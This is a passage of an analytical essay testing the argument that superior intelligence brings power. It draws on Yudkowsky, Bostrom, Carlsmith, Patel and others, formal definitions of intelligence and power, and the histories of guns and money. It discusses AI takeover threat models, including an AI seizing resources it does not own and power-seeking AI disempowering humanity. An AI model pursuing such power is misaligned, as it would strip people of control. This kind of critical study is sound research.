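# Does intelligence explain power? The argument from guns and money

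## The argument that guns and money are products of intelligence

Intelligence and power are different, and people who think about advanced AI disagree over how closely they are related. Intelligence here means how well an agent predicts, plans, learns and invents, regardless of what it owns or is permitted to do. (Rival definitions exist, and some of them include power.) Power means the ability to bring about the outcomes one chooses, even against opposition. A dull heir to a large company may have far more power than a brilliant prisoner.

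The question matters for AI because a computer program starts out with no hands, weapons, bank account or legal rights. Some people conclude that it would stay harmless however clever it became. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered them in a short 2007 essay, *The Power of Intelligence*. Yudkowsky is an American writer on AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI and hosts the essay on its website.

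Most of the essay responds to three common objections. People say that intelligence is no match for a gun, ask where an AI would get money, and point out that professional success also takes other qualities, such as charisma. Yudkowsky answers each time that these things come from the brain, since humans invented guns and money, and charisma is itself something a brain does. He writes that people talk "as if guns had grown on trees", or as if the first humans had found banknotes falling from the sky and shops already open in the forest.

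### The animal that could not excrete steel

Yudkowsky illustrates the point with animals of five million years ago, whose weapons are parts of their bodies. Predators have teeth and claws, and their prey have shells, horns and venom. Each advance in one species leads to a response in another, and no species has won this immensely long arms race. Then a soft animal appears with none of these weapons or defenses. An imagined observer who has watched all of evolution so far reasons that cutting stone takes steel, and that the animal cannot excrete steel, find steel blades lying around, or get its body nearly hot enough to melt metal. The observer also thinks that its fingers are far too big to grasp DNA, and that evolution would need at least another ten million years to let it fly across continents.

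The observer was right about human anatomy, and people still cannot excrete steel. But they made fires hotter than any body, used the fires to extract metal from rock, made tools from the metal and used those tools to make better ones, and eventually some of them walked on the Moon. The observer's mistake was to treat what the animal could do directly with its body as a limit on what it could ever do. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake when they tell him that an AI can do nothing interesting over the Internet until a human programmer builds it a robot body.

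This works as an argument against ruling things out, but it doesn't help us rule things in. The observer who says "impossible" is wrong. But an observer could reasonably ask which route the animal would take, how long it would need and what it would use up along the way, and the story can't be used to answer those questions.

### Charisma, and the breadth of the word "intelligence"

Yudkowsky suspects that many people hear "intelligence" and think of book-smarts, such as a chess grandmaster who can't get a date or a professor who couldn't survive outside a university. He thinks instead of a human being, with everything a human being can do, so his idea of intelligence includes charisma. Reading a face, guessing what a listener wants to hear and choosing when to pause all happen in the brain, even if the charming person can't explain how they do it.

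Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, repeat the point on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Isn't intelligence overrated?* They accept that nerds do not run the world, but they care about the property that separates humans from mice. It includes the orator's ability to move a crowd and the soldier's ability to aim a rifle, as well as the engineer's skills.

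This refutes the idea that an AI would have to be good at calculation but socially helpless. But if intelligence includes the full range of human mental abilities, then an AI that proves theorems better than anyone alive is not yet more intelligent than people in the sense the argument needs. It would have to be better at oratory too. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that developers make AI systems smarter by training them on particular valuable tasks such as coding, and he doubts that this kind of skill is closely tied to power. He does not deny that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives. The remark that charisma comes from the brain also doesn't account for assets outside it, such as an audience that has already decided to listen.

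Superintelligence is defined just as broadly, as a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all kinds of thinking. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) explicitly included social skills, along with scientific creativity and general wisdom. He left open what such a mind would run on, but he excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are worse than a single brain at many others, such as holding a real-time conversation. Bostrom's later definition, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his views, calls this definition fuzzy, and it does depend heavily on which domains are of interest. Bostrom's own list of "cognitive superpowers" includes strategy, hacking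 and social manipulation, which are plausibly kinds of thinking, but also economic productivity, and a mind can produce very little without machines, materials and customers.

Apart from that stray item, the definition describes how well a system thinks. It doesn't specify what the system owns, who trusts it or which machines respond to its commands. Whether a superintelligence would be powerful is therefore a further question, and any answer needs an argument. A looser definition can obscure this. On his personal website, Yudkowsky describes superintelligence as "something far more capable than a human", where "capable" could mean good at thinking or able to get things done.

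### Five steps, two conclusions

Yudkowsky does not number his premises. The reasoning that people take from the essay runs roughly like this:

1. Humans began with neither guns nor money.
2. They got both by thinking.
3. So having no guns or money now does not permanently keep an intelligent agent from power. (Call this the weak conclusion.)
4. More intelligence yields more and better tools.
5. So an AI more intelligent than people would be more powerful than people. (Call this the strong conclusion.)

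One case is enough to establish the weak conclusion, because it denies only the universal claim that those without guns can never gain power. The human species is a counterexample to that claim, however long humans took and however lucky they were. The conclusion is weak because it leaves out time and luck. It is compatible with a wait of a hundred thousand years, and humans had advantages that an AI might not have. They had hands, and nobody else had guns while they were inventing theirs. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, a post from the online forum LessWrong, adds that when humans overtook the other animals, there were no bank accounts or other locks that open only for particular people, because humans had yet to create them.

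Step 4 makes a different kind of claim, that the supply of useful tools rises with intelligence. A single species that got guns by thinking cannot establish that trend, just as one tall basketball champion cannot establish how many points an extra inch of height is worth. Suppose that making a tool takes both a design and a factory. Economists would call the factory a complement to the design, meaning an input that another input needs in order to be useful. A better designer with the same factory would raise output only until the factory reached capacity. In that case, humans would have got guns by thinking and the weak conclusion would be true, but step 4 would still fail beyond a certain level of intelligence.

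A defender of step 4 can call on a small piece of mathematics. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets it out for resources in general. Hold fixed the agent's objective, its history and the model of its environment, and let the set of plans open to it grow from $\Pi_1$ to a larger set $\Pi_2$ that contains all the old plans. If every old plan keeps its value and costs nothing extra to keep, then

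$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi) \ge \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi),$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the expected value of following plan $\pi$, and "sup" picks out the highest value that plans in the set can reach or approach. In words, extra options cannot lower the best result within reach. But the two sides may be equal, in which case the new tools bought nothing, and the inequality is silent on whether the agent will find the good plan. The condition about old plans keeping their value is also a heavy one in a conflict. If a government sees an AI building a weapon, it will start to treat the AI differently, and plans that relied on the government's indifference are suddenly worth less than before.

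The move from step 4 to step 5 can also fail, even if more intelligence always means better tools. Step 4 compares an agent with a less intelligent version of itself, while the strong conclusion compares it with several billion people who already own almost everything and can switch off its electricity. The strong conclusion requires the gain from intelligence to be big enough, and arrive early enough, to outweigh a difference in position, meaning the resources, tools, legal rights, allies and access that an agent has at a given moment. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to this leap in his review of Bostrom's book on superintelligence. *Superintelligence 8*, a post from a reading group on the book, reproduces a passage in which he objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. One can share Davis's doubt and still believe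 that intelligence brings some power, or even a lot.

### How much Yudkowsky asserts

In the 2007 essay he asserts steps 1 to 3. He is answering people who think the question is settled, and one counterexample is enough to reopen it. He never writes that intelligence can do without materials, helpers or time. He also concedes a lot about money. He writes that it exists "because we go on believing in it", and only for humans, since bees will not trade honey for an electronic transfer.

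That concession makes money an odd product of intelligence. Somebody who works out how to build a gun, and finds the metal and powder, can have a gun, but somebody who works out the idea of money has no money until other people agree to accept the tokens. So "they got both by thinking" holds for money only if "they" means a great many people thinking compatible thoughts year after year. To use human money, an AI would somehow have to fit into those shared beliefs.

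The essay's tone does suggest more than its logic supports. Yudkowsky credits one "trick" with curing smallpox, building airplanes, cultivating wheat and taming fire, and he calls it a serious failure of imagination to think that intelligence is good for so little. He closes by ranking it far above electricity in both power and danger. Readers will come away expecting that more of the trick would do more, which is step 4, though the essay only implies it. Yudkowsky doesn't give a rate or describe a contest between a new intelligence and people who already have the guns. He argues for the strong conclusion elsewhere, for example in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* on the book's website, where the chess champion Magnus Carlsen gives up a rook and still beats most opponents. It seems fairest to credit the essay with only the weak conclusion and require separate support for the strong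 one.

Bostrom (2009) came closer to stating what step 4 requires in *Superintelligence*, a three-page answer to a magazine's question about what will change everything. He argued in much the same way that humanity owes its dominance to brains, not to muscles or teeth. He credited brains with complex social organisation and the accumulation of technical, economic and scientific advances. He then called human brain power "arguably" the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation. If he is right, extra intelligence relieves the main constraint and speeds up everything that depends on it. If the main constraint is something else, such as the number of laboratories or the time an experiment takes, extra intelligence will do much less. He offers no evidence for this claim in the piece, and much of the dispute depends on whether it is true.

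### Carlsmith's more guarded version

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a long report on AI risk, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Like Yudkowsky, he begins with the strangeness of the human species, and his examples are Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon copper mine. He writes that something about our minds "seems centrally important" to making such things possible. He argues that abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and cooperating give people the power to transform the world, but that people have this power collectively and the abilities work "in the context of the culture and technology we inherit and create".

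Carlsmith concedes with "inherit" that no generation of inventors starts from nothing, and with "collectively" that the powerful party has been a group. He also defines intelligence separately from power. He means being better at things like planning and learning, and expressly not at achieving objectives, so he leaves open whether the more intelligent party wins. He calls the popular argument from human dominance over chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight".

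Carlsmith's cautious formula leaves open how much of human power comes from intelligence and how much from accumulated culture. He acknowledges that one can debate whether intelligence, even combined with accumulating culture, is the best explanation of human control. But if someone attributes that control entirely to groups and technology, he replies that artificial agents could also form groups and build technology, and that doing so better than humans is part of what would make them formidable.

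He also treats the strong conclusion differently from the five-step argument, which derives human defeat from superior intelligence. He instead makes it a premise, one of six in his case for catastrophe, that the power-seeking of AI systems would grow until it disempowered humanity, and he assigns a probability to each premise separately. When he published the report, he put the probability that all six hold by 2070 at about 5 percent; in May 2022 he raised it above 10 percent. That estimate also depends on whether anyone builds such systems and whether they have bad objectives, so it is weak evidence about step 5 alone.

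### Where the main objections strike

Most of the serious objections can grant the weak conclusion. They go after particular steps.

The objection from accumulated knowledge is aimed at step 2: the thinking that led to guns took many people and many generations, so it is poor evidence of what any one mind can do. (Kaj Sotala, in *Why care about artificial intelligence?*, observes that an AI could use the accumulated knowledge and infrastructure too.)

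Materials and time matter for step 4. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* considers how long it would take to develop any technology an AI might work on, and what resources the work would need. A related worry about this step is that the world may be too unpredictable for better thinking to help much. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that, for this reason, even highly capable AI may not do much better than human experts at many practical tasks.

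Step 5 does not follow from step 4, because the agent that invents a thing may not own or control it. Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. An AI might take what it does not own, but *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) points out that the familiar takeover stories assume it will find a way to do so, even though developing one would itself take learning and resources.

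The objection from cooperation applies directly to step 5. Patel attributes power mostly to having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with you, and much less to outthinking them.

Patel's complaint about circular definitions concerns the wording of step 5. If intelligence just means the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then the more intelligent party is more powerful by definition, and Stalin would count as the most intelligent person who ever lived.

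## What "intelligence" and "power" mean in the argument

Patel's complaint came out of a conversation in which he had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains. The other person replied that, by that definition, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted the point. Intelligence can be defined more narrowly, such as by skill at manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes, but the most powerful people don't have the most of that skill. Patel suspects that extreme power may be even less correlated with it than with height.

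Psychologists have proposed both kinds of definition, and *Universal Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), reproduces many of them. Robert Sternberg defines "successful intelligence" as the skill of achieving what you want in life within your society and culture. Lewis Terman, who produced the English version of the first modern intelligence test, defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking. Legg and Hutter also mention that if success meant leaving many offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth, which is a biological version of the Stalin problem.

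### What each definition does to the five steps

Patel's first definition makes step 5 nearly true by wording alone, although an agent could succeed at most things and still lose the one fight that mattered. The definition also removes most of the argument's content. Step 2 becomes the claim that humans got guns and money through their ability to get what they wanted, which explains nothing.

The disagreement is then about whether anybody will build an AI that is "more intelligent than people" in this sense. To tell whether somebody had, we would have to check what the AI owned and who obeyed it, because brilliant mathematics wouldn't be enough to show this. Under this definition, a developer could raise an AI's intelligence by opening a bank account for it, or lower it by changing a password the AI needs.

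Under the second definition, step 5 is the claim that an AI better than people at abstract reasoning would be more powerful than people. This could easily be false, so it needs evidence of how far abstract reasoning helps in making tools, and how far tools give control over people who already have tools. Step 2 also becomes weaker, because persuading strangers to accept a coin does not obviously require abstract reasoning.

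People sometimes switch definitions halfway through the argument. They take an AI's exam results as proof that it is more intelligent than people, which is fair on the narrow definition, and then infer that it will get its way, which is fair on the wide one. The conclusion doesn't follow, because neither definition supports both steps.

In addition to Patel's two definitions, Legg and Hutter quote one from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This definition excludes whatever helps achieve goals but isn't computation, such as muscles, money and friends. It includes predicting, planning, learning, inventing and reading faces. A reader who replied to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum uses intelligence in this broad sense, arguing that an AI with the right training data could combine a great physicist's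 understanding with a politician's feel for people. On McCarthy's definition, the strong conclusion is still a factual claim, but the observation that physicists don't run the world is weaker evidence against it, because skill at physics is only a small part of what the definition covers.

### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter looked for what the psychologists' definitions had in common and condensed it into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." That is almost exactly the answer that got Patel into trouble. They then turned the sentence into mathematics:

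$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The left side, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the score of an agent $\pi$, which they call its universal intelligence. The agent is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next action, based on the history of its observations, rewards and actions. An environment $\mu$ is a matching rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The game with fair coins and the game with heavily loaded coins are different environments. With fair coins, the player should always guess one. With heavily loaded coins, a player who learns will eventually notice the bias and may change the guess.

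$V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which the total never exceeds 1, and $E$ is the set of all such environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. The sum is the total of the agent's weighted expected rewards across all environments in $E$.

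The measure needs weights because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. People who see 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test answer 10, although a more complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next number. An agent that expects simple patterns will on average do well on this measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in decision-making but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two agents with different strengths, and Legg and Hutter admit that even using a different reference computer can do this.

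Nobody can use the formula directly as a test, because a computer can only approach the true value in the limit. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build. Still, the formula makes precise where the agent starts, which the verbal definition left vague.

An agent's starting position is part of the environment. A world where it starts with an army and one where it starts in a locked cell are two different values of $\mu$, and the same agent gets a result in each. Suppose there are only two environments, weighted equally, and the agent starts as the heir to a company in one and as a prisoner in the other. A clever agent would collect 0.9 as the heir and 0.2 as the prisoner, while a dull one would collect 0.6 and 0.1. The clever agent is more intelligent because its average is 0.55 and the dull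 agent's is 0.35. But if the clever agent is in fact the prisoner and the dull one is the heir, the dull agent collects three times as much.

Success in the actual world is only one term of the sum, probably with a tiny weight. If it takes a thousand bits to describe the actual world and the agent's place in it, total failure there can directly lower the agent's score by at most $2^{-1000}$. An agent that fails here would presumably fail in many similar worlds too, which would lower its score further. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also gets a very low score, because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue could do nothing in the others.

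Legg and Hutter use an example to separate intelligence from success even within one environment. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who says yes gets the note, and one who says no loses it. After a few rounds, any intelligent player says yes every time. But the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A very dim player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that an intelligent agent takes the actions that are most likely to succeed, as far as it could be expected to know.

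So the formula mostly avoids Patel's objection. Stalin's score would include how well he would have done as a fisherman or in the coin game, not just how he did in the Soviet Union with a party and a secret police at hand. Nothing suggests that he would have been exceptional in those other roles. The strong conclusion is also no longer true by definition, because a high average does not guarantee a good result from a particular bad position.

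The escape is incomplete, however, because money and allies count as part of the environment, but the agent's computing resources count as part of the agent. Legg and Hutter refuse to adjust for those resources. They argue that a rat with human-level learning would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller. Buying a bigger computer for an AI, so that it can search further ahead, therefore increases its intelligence as the formula measures it. A human can buy very little that has the same effect on a human brain.

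### Speaking of capability and power instead

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that intelligence is not well defined as a comparison between species, let alone measurable on a single scale. They also think people should worry about power rather than intelligence, because the effects of AI depend on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Humans have gained enormous power since prehistory through knowledge and tools, with very little change in their biology. In a sense, Narayanan and Kapoor write, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their pre-technological ancestors.

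Narayanan and Kapoor replace the usual ladder of intelligence with a diagram of two arrows. The first runs from rising AI capability to rising AI power, and the second from power to loss of control. Each arrow represents a claimed causal link that people can try to interrupt. Narayanan and Kapoor describe those who worry about superintelligence as pessimistic about interrupting the first link, so they focus on the second and try to make sure that an AI with great power would not use it against humans. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to stop AI systems from acquiring that much power.

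The diagram improves on the five steps because someone who reads "more intelligent, so more powerful" can miss that anything has to happen in between, while an arrow prompts readers to ask how the AI would get from one to the other. The diagram also shows that a person can expect capabilities to grow without limit, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, and still reject the strong conclusion.

Changing the vocabulary doesn't remove the ambiguity. If "capability" includes the capability to win an election or command an army, then the first arrow runs from power to power, which brings back Patel's circle. To avoid this, "capability" has to mean what a system can do with the permissions and equipment it has been given, or in some standard test. The observation about prehistory shows only that power can grow while brains stay the same, so brains alone can't explain the growth. Yudkowsky asked where the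 tools came from, and he could reply that no other animal produced them.

The definition of power is also rather loose. It covers changes to the environment that nobody chose, such as the large-scale effects of a flood or a person accidentally knocking over a lamp.

### Power as influence and as a range of options

Social scientists usually define power as a relation between people. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber defines it as the probability that one party to a social relationship will get his way even when others resist, "regardless of the basis on which this probability rests". Because this definition leaves the basis open, intelligence may be one basis of power and a gun another, but neither is part of what the word means.

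In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl starts from the idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He measures the amount of power as the difference A makes to the probability that B does it. If a student would read a book with probability 0.01, but with probability 0.99 after his professor threatens to fail him, the professor's power over the student's reading is 0.98. A man on a street corner who orders motorists to drive on the right has no power over them, because they would drive on the right anyway.

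Dahl separates the base of power from the means. The professor's base is the right to fail students, and the means is the threat. A base is inert until somebody exploits it, which is one obvious use for intelligence, since it takes some insight to see which threat or promise will work on whom. But a clever person with no base has nothing to threaten with. Dahl lists charm and charisma among the bases of a president's power, next to the veto and the ability to hand out jobs, so his distinction between base and means is not quite the distinction between a person's position and their mind.

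He also found that there is no natural way to rank people by power. Dahl could get ten students to attend a Friday afternoon exam almost without fail. The New Haven police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. He thought nobody could say which had more power without choosing an arbitrary way to weigh the number of people, the kind of behaviour and the change in probability against one another. The strong conclusion compares an AI with people as though there were a natural ranking.

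Both definitions concern what *studying power*, a page on the website Who Rules America?, calls distributive power, or who has power over whom. They leave out much of what impressed Yudkowsky, since a person can cure a disease or melt iron without making anyone else do anything. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) offers definitions that cover both power over people and the power to do things. It models an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in various outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a set of probabilities for those outcomes. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

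He gives four versions of "wider". Writing $\mathcal{L}(t)$ for the set of lotteries available in situation $t$, the simplest version is that $t_1$ gives at least as much power as $t_2$ if

$$\mathcal{L}(t_2) \subseteq \mathcal{L}(t_1),$$

that is, if everything the agent could do in $t_2$ it can also do in $t_1$. A prisoner who finds a key, and can still stay in the cell if she likes, has gained power in this sense. The second version is stricter and requires the range to grow in every direction, which Tarsney thinks more money, energy or computing power might roughly achieve. The third allows a relabelling of outcomes before the comparison. An official who can guarantee any one of three outcomes then has more power than an official who can guarantee either of two others, even though their lists don't overlap. The fourth combines the relabelling with the requirement of growth in every direction.

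Many pairs of situations still can't be ranked. Tarsney proves this with a choice between two kinds of influence, which can be illustrated with four outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out one outcome, and each of the other three then has a chance of 1/3. In the second, it can favour one outcome, which then has a chance of 1/2, while the others have 1/6 each. An agent that wants to avoid one outcome and is content with any other is better off in the first situation, because the second leaves a 1/6 chance of the outcome it wants to avoid. An agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care which of the others it gets otherwise is better off in the second, where its chance of success is 1/2 instead of 1/3. So if we know nothing about agents' goals, no complete ranking of situations by power can tell us which situation they are more likely to choose.

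The difficulty goes away at the extreme, because an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have at least as many options as anybody. The strong conclusion is clear enough if it means that an AI would come close to this. But if it means only that the AI would have somewhat more power than people, it may be neither true nor false until somebody specifies power over what.

Tarsney's kind of power can also be shared. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would go along with any topping one of them suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. One party's power is the other's loss only when their aims conflict. Since the strong conclusion is about a conflict, it helps to keep Weber's resistance in the definition alongside Tarsney's range of options.

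Tarsney's framework brings in intelligence through information. An agent that learns something before it acts can still do everything it could do before, and can also base its action on what it learned, so free information never reduces its options. But his agents always pick their best option, and to see what intelligence adds to a position, we need agents that can overlook things.

### A good chooser against a rich one

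Agent A finds its best option 95 percent of the time and otherwise gets nothing, but its best option is worth only 10. Agent B picks at random between an option worth 0 and one worth 100. The expected values are

$$0.95 \times 10 = 9.5 \quad\text{for A}, \qquad 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 100 = 50 \quad\text{for B}.$$

A chooses much better than B, but B gets more than five times as much. Choosing perfectly would add only half a point for A, whose best option is worth 10, but 50 points for B. In this case, better thinking is worth a hundred times more to the agent that is already rich. This is a reason to doubt that intelligence will close gaps by itself, because the people who own things can also become cleverer or hire clever people.

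So far A has only chosen among fixed options, but the argument from guns was about making new ones. Suppose A uses each round to improve its position, so that its best option triples from 10 to 30 to 90, while B's options stay the same. A then expects 9.5, 28.5 and 85.5 in the first three rounds, and B expects 50 in each. A overtakes B in the third round, though B still leads in total, 150 to 123.5. In the fourth round A expects 256.5 and takes the lead in total too.

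This result depends on the tripling, and the numbers are invented. If growth were 10 percent a round, A would not pass B until the nineteenth round, and B might have used that time to respond. The tripling may also require something that B controls, such as electricity or a workshop. If B refuses it from the start, A stays at 9.5 however well it chooses. If B is as careless about refusing as about everything else, and blocks the growth at random half the time, A's best option doubles on average instead of tripling. A then expects 38 in the third round and 76 in the fourth, so it passes B one round later than it would have if B had never blocked the growth.

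## How guns and money came about: individual minds and accumulated knowledge

Guns and money came from many people who each changed something they had inherited, usually for their own reasons, and most could not have imagined where the changes would lead. Step 2, the claim that humans got guns and money by thinking, can be misread to mean that one person had the idea of a gun and built it. How much the step supports the argument depends on how much of this development was due to intelligence and how much to inherited knowledge.

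### From an elixir to a musket

Chinese alchemists discovered gunpowder by accident while heating saltpetre and sulphur, partly in search of drugs that would prolong life. The Chinese word for gunpowder still means "fire medicine". A Daoist text, usually dated to the ninth century or a little later, warns against heating these substances with honey, because people who tried it had burned their hands, their faces and the house they were working in. The *Wujing Zongyao*, a Chinese military manual from 1044, contains several recipes for gunpowder, though these early mixtures burned better than they exploded.

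The next device was the fire lance, a tube of powder fixed to a spear that sprayed flame at an attacker. Defenders of the Chinese city of De'an used fire lances in 1132. Later makers added scraps of metal or pottery that flew out with the flame, and a chronicle describes a bamboo version from 1259 that shot a pellet. Metal barrels, which could withstand stronger powder, replaced bamboo. The oldest surviving guns date from the thirteenth century, roughly four hundred years after the warning about the honey.

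Gunpowder soon reached Europe, where the government of Florence was ordering cannon by 1326. Founders who knew how to cast church bells could cast gun barrels. In the fifteenth century, powder makers learned to form gunpowder into grains, which burned more evenly and kept better. Gunsmiths in the same century developed the matchlock, a mechanism that lowers a smouldering cord into the powder when the soldier pulls a trigger. Soldiers were carrying muskets in the sixteenth century. The sequence took about seven hundred years, or twenty-eight generations of twenty-five years each.

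Nobody could have planned this route. An alchemist trying to make a musket in 850 would have needed metallurgy and a powder that did not yet exist.

### Why Europe gained most from a Chinese invention

By the late eighteenth century European states had better guns than China, despite China's long head start. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the economic historian Philip Hoffman attributes this to rulers' incentives to spend money on war. He models European politics as a tournament in which rulers competed for territory, glory and victory over religious enemies. The more a ruler spent on war, the more chances his armies and gunmakers had to stumble on an improvement, which his rivals then copied.

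Hoffman argues that such a tournament improves guns only if wars are frequent and rulers spend heavily on them, put the money into gunpowder weapons rather than older ones such as cavalry, and can adopt one another's improvements. Western Europe met all of these conditions for centuries. China often had a single emperor with no rival of similar size, and its most dangerous enemies were often nomads on horseback, against whom early guns were of limited use. The historian Tonio Andrade gives a compatible account in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), where he argues that Chinese gunmaking kept up well during periods of intense war and fell behind during a long peace that began in the mid-eighteenth century.

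Hoffman argues that Europeans improved guns much faster than the Chinese because their rulers faced different enemies. This explanation works even if the two populations were equally intelligent, so it is evidence against treating the quality of a society's weapons as a measure of its people's intelligence. But because Hoffman's comparison holds intelligence roughly fixed, it doesn't show what would have happened if one side had been much more intelligent.

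### Silver, coins and ledgers

Money took much longer to develop than guns. In the third millennium BC, officials in Mesopotamia recorded debts of barley and silver on clay tablets. People paid silver by weight, so they needed a balance, and the shekel was originally a unit of weight. By about 1750 BC, credit was common enough for Hammurabi's laws in Babylon to set interest rates of a third on grain and a fifth on silver.

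Around 600 BC or somewhat earlier, the Lydians in what is now western Turkey began to stamp small lumps of a gold and silver alloy. The stamp was a kind of guarantee, so people receiving the coins had less need to test and weigh them. In medieval Italy, bankers let their customers pay one another by moving a sum from one page of a ledger to another. Amsterdam founded a public bank for such transfers in 1609, more than four thousand years after the Mesopotamian debt records.

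Every stage in the development of money depended on things other people had already worked out, such as writing, arithmetic, accurate scales and courts that enforced debts. The process took more than 150 generations, and most of the people who contributed were solving small, local payment problems.

### The same brain with different powers

Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that human power has grown since prehistory with little change in biology can be made into an objection about timing. Skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco show that people had brains about as large as ours some 300,000 years ago, although brain shape kept changing long afterwards. For nearly all of the time since, nobody had guns, money, farms or writing. David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, makes this point in his book *Better without AI*, which a reader quotes in the LessWrong discussion *Humans, chimpanzees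 and other animals*. Chapman writes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He attributes the technologies that changed this to cultural evolution, and thinks the gains since the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from better brains.

(One reader in the same discussion thinks this kind of claim underrates hunter-gatherers, who already depended on cooking, grinding and other techniques that they had to learn from each other. "No more powerful than chimpanzees" does seem too strong for people who had fire and spears.)

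Chapman's conclusion about brains *alone* is hard to resist, but it answers only one of two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is why humans have guns now but didn't 50,000 years ago, when their brains were similar. The second is why humans have guns and chimpanzees, whose brains are different, don't. Accumulated knowledge could almost entirely explain the first difference while intelligence still explained much of the second.

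A toy model shows how both could be true. Let $K_t$ be a population's stock of useful technique in generation $t$. In each generation people add a fraction $a$ to the stock and forget a fraction $f$ of it, so

$$K_{t+1} = (1 + a - f)\,K_t.$$

Suppose humans add 2 percent to their stock of knowledge each generation and forget 1 percent. After 2,000 generations, or about 50,000 years, the stock is about 440 million times larger, even though their brains haven't changed. Half of it dates from the last seventy generations. Anyone living at the end would look back on a long period when almost nothing seemed to happen, followed by a sudden rise.

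Now suppose another species adds 1 percent and forgets 2 percent. Its stock shrinks to what each generation can work out for itself. The two species' rates of learning and forgetting each differ by only one percentage point, but that is enough for the first to end up with muskets while the second has sticks. The numbers are invented, and real technique does not grow so smoothly. But if accumulation works anything like this, the enormous gap in power between humans and chimpanzees is compatible with a fairly small gap between their minds.

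### Can the step be repeated?

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), the writer Magnus Vinding describes the difference between humans and chimpanzees as a step from zero to one. Humans acquired symbolic language and technology that each generation improves, while chimpanzees had neither. He argues that this step can happen only once. People can build bigger libraries and harvest more energy, but they can't again go from having no external memory to having one. He concludes that the difference between an AI and humans could not be like the difference between humans and chimpanzees. He adds that the step happened mostly between early and modern humans, through culture as much as biology.

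*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives a reason to suspect that something like a threshold exists. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but they don't control leopards, and leopards sometimes kill them. If power rose smoothly with intelligence, we would expect the cleverest animal in each place to dominate the others, but the post's author knows of no such pattern. He leaves open whether a similar divide exists between people and a future AI.

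The toy model gives Vinding some support, because a species can cross from shrinking to growing only once. But his phrase "cannot be repeated" leaves out how fast a species' knowledge grows after crossing. A third species that added 3 percent in each generation and forgot 1 percent would reach the humans' final stock in about 1,000 generations instead of 2,000. It would be far ahead at any given date without having crossed a new threshold. A LessWrong reader who agrees with Vinding's general view also arrives at the question of speed. He thinks a being either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, so an AI could differ from people only in how fast it does so, and he asks how large that difference would be.

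### What children can do that apes cannot

Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, investigated what kind of mental difference separates humans from other apes. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests were about the physical world, such as remembering where a reward was, comparing quantities and working out which tool would reach a reward. Others were about dealing with other individuals, such as copying a solution, following a gaze or understanding a gesture.

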